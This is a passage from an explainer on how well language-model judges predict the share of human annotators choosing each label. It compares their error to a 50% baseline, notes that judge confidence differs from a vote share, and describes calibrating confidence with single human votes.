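| Ambiguous emotion | 25 | 19 | 25 | 14 |

On the divided items, the true share is always within 17 points of 50%, so always answering "50%" would have given a lower error than the chat and reasoning models' averages on every task. The small model's 9-point error on chatbot preferences is only slightly better than a guess of 50%, which is off by 10 points when five annotators split 3–2. On random items, the small model's predictions of which preference pairs would divide people had almost no correlation with the actual disagreement (0.003), compared with 0.18 for the chat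 models.

Part of the error on random items comes from the human data, because a share based on a few votes is imprecise. The language models are also more than a year old, but bigger models improved more at predicting the majority's choice than at predicting divided opinion. In a sample of cases where a reasoning model and a chat model disagreed, the reasoning model usually made predictions as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

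*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that fine-tuned models predicted disagreement better when they were given annotators' demographic attributes and identities. With identities, the models predicted the spread of ratings almost equally well whether disagreement was high or low, on every task except offensiveness. But an annotator's identity is useful only if the model was trained on that person's labels.

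A small overall error can also hide large errors for particular groups. In the earlier version of the Pell Grant example, the two income groups split 95 to 5 in opposite directions, and the population vote share is 72.5%. A model that predicts 72.5% for everyone has no overall error but is off by 22.5 points for high-income people and 67.5 points for low-income people.

### Why a judge's confidence is not a vote share

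A judge's confidence usually measures how likely its answer is to be correct. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. A judge that is 100% confident in the majority's answer is right, and a standard calibration test would find no error. As a prediction of the vote share, though, 100% is off by 40 points.

Using the judge's confidence as a soft label can therefore inflate the lead, as an overconfident annotator's percentage does. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Ni and colleagues asked each model ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. This almost always estimated the human share less accurately than asking for the proportion directly.

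Disagreement among different models may be a better sign that people will disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. A developer could use this disagreement to decide which pairs to send to people, without substituting the models' votes for human votes.

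A model's confidence still gives some information about human votes. Wang and Li found that when models classified news sentences as factual or as the writer's opinion, higher confidence was generally associated with a larger share of people choosing the same category. They found no clear pattern for sentences the models classified as mixed.

A developer can convert the judge's confidence into a rough vote share by collecting one human vote per pair. Suppose people label 200 random pairs on which the judge is at least 95% confident, and agree with it on 78% of them. These labels cost about $144 and show that 0.78 is a better soft label for such pairs than 0.95. However, single votes can estimate only the average agreement across such pairs, not how much people disagree about any one of them.
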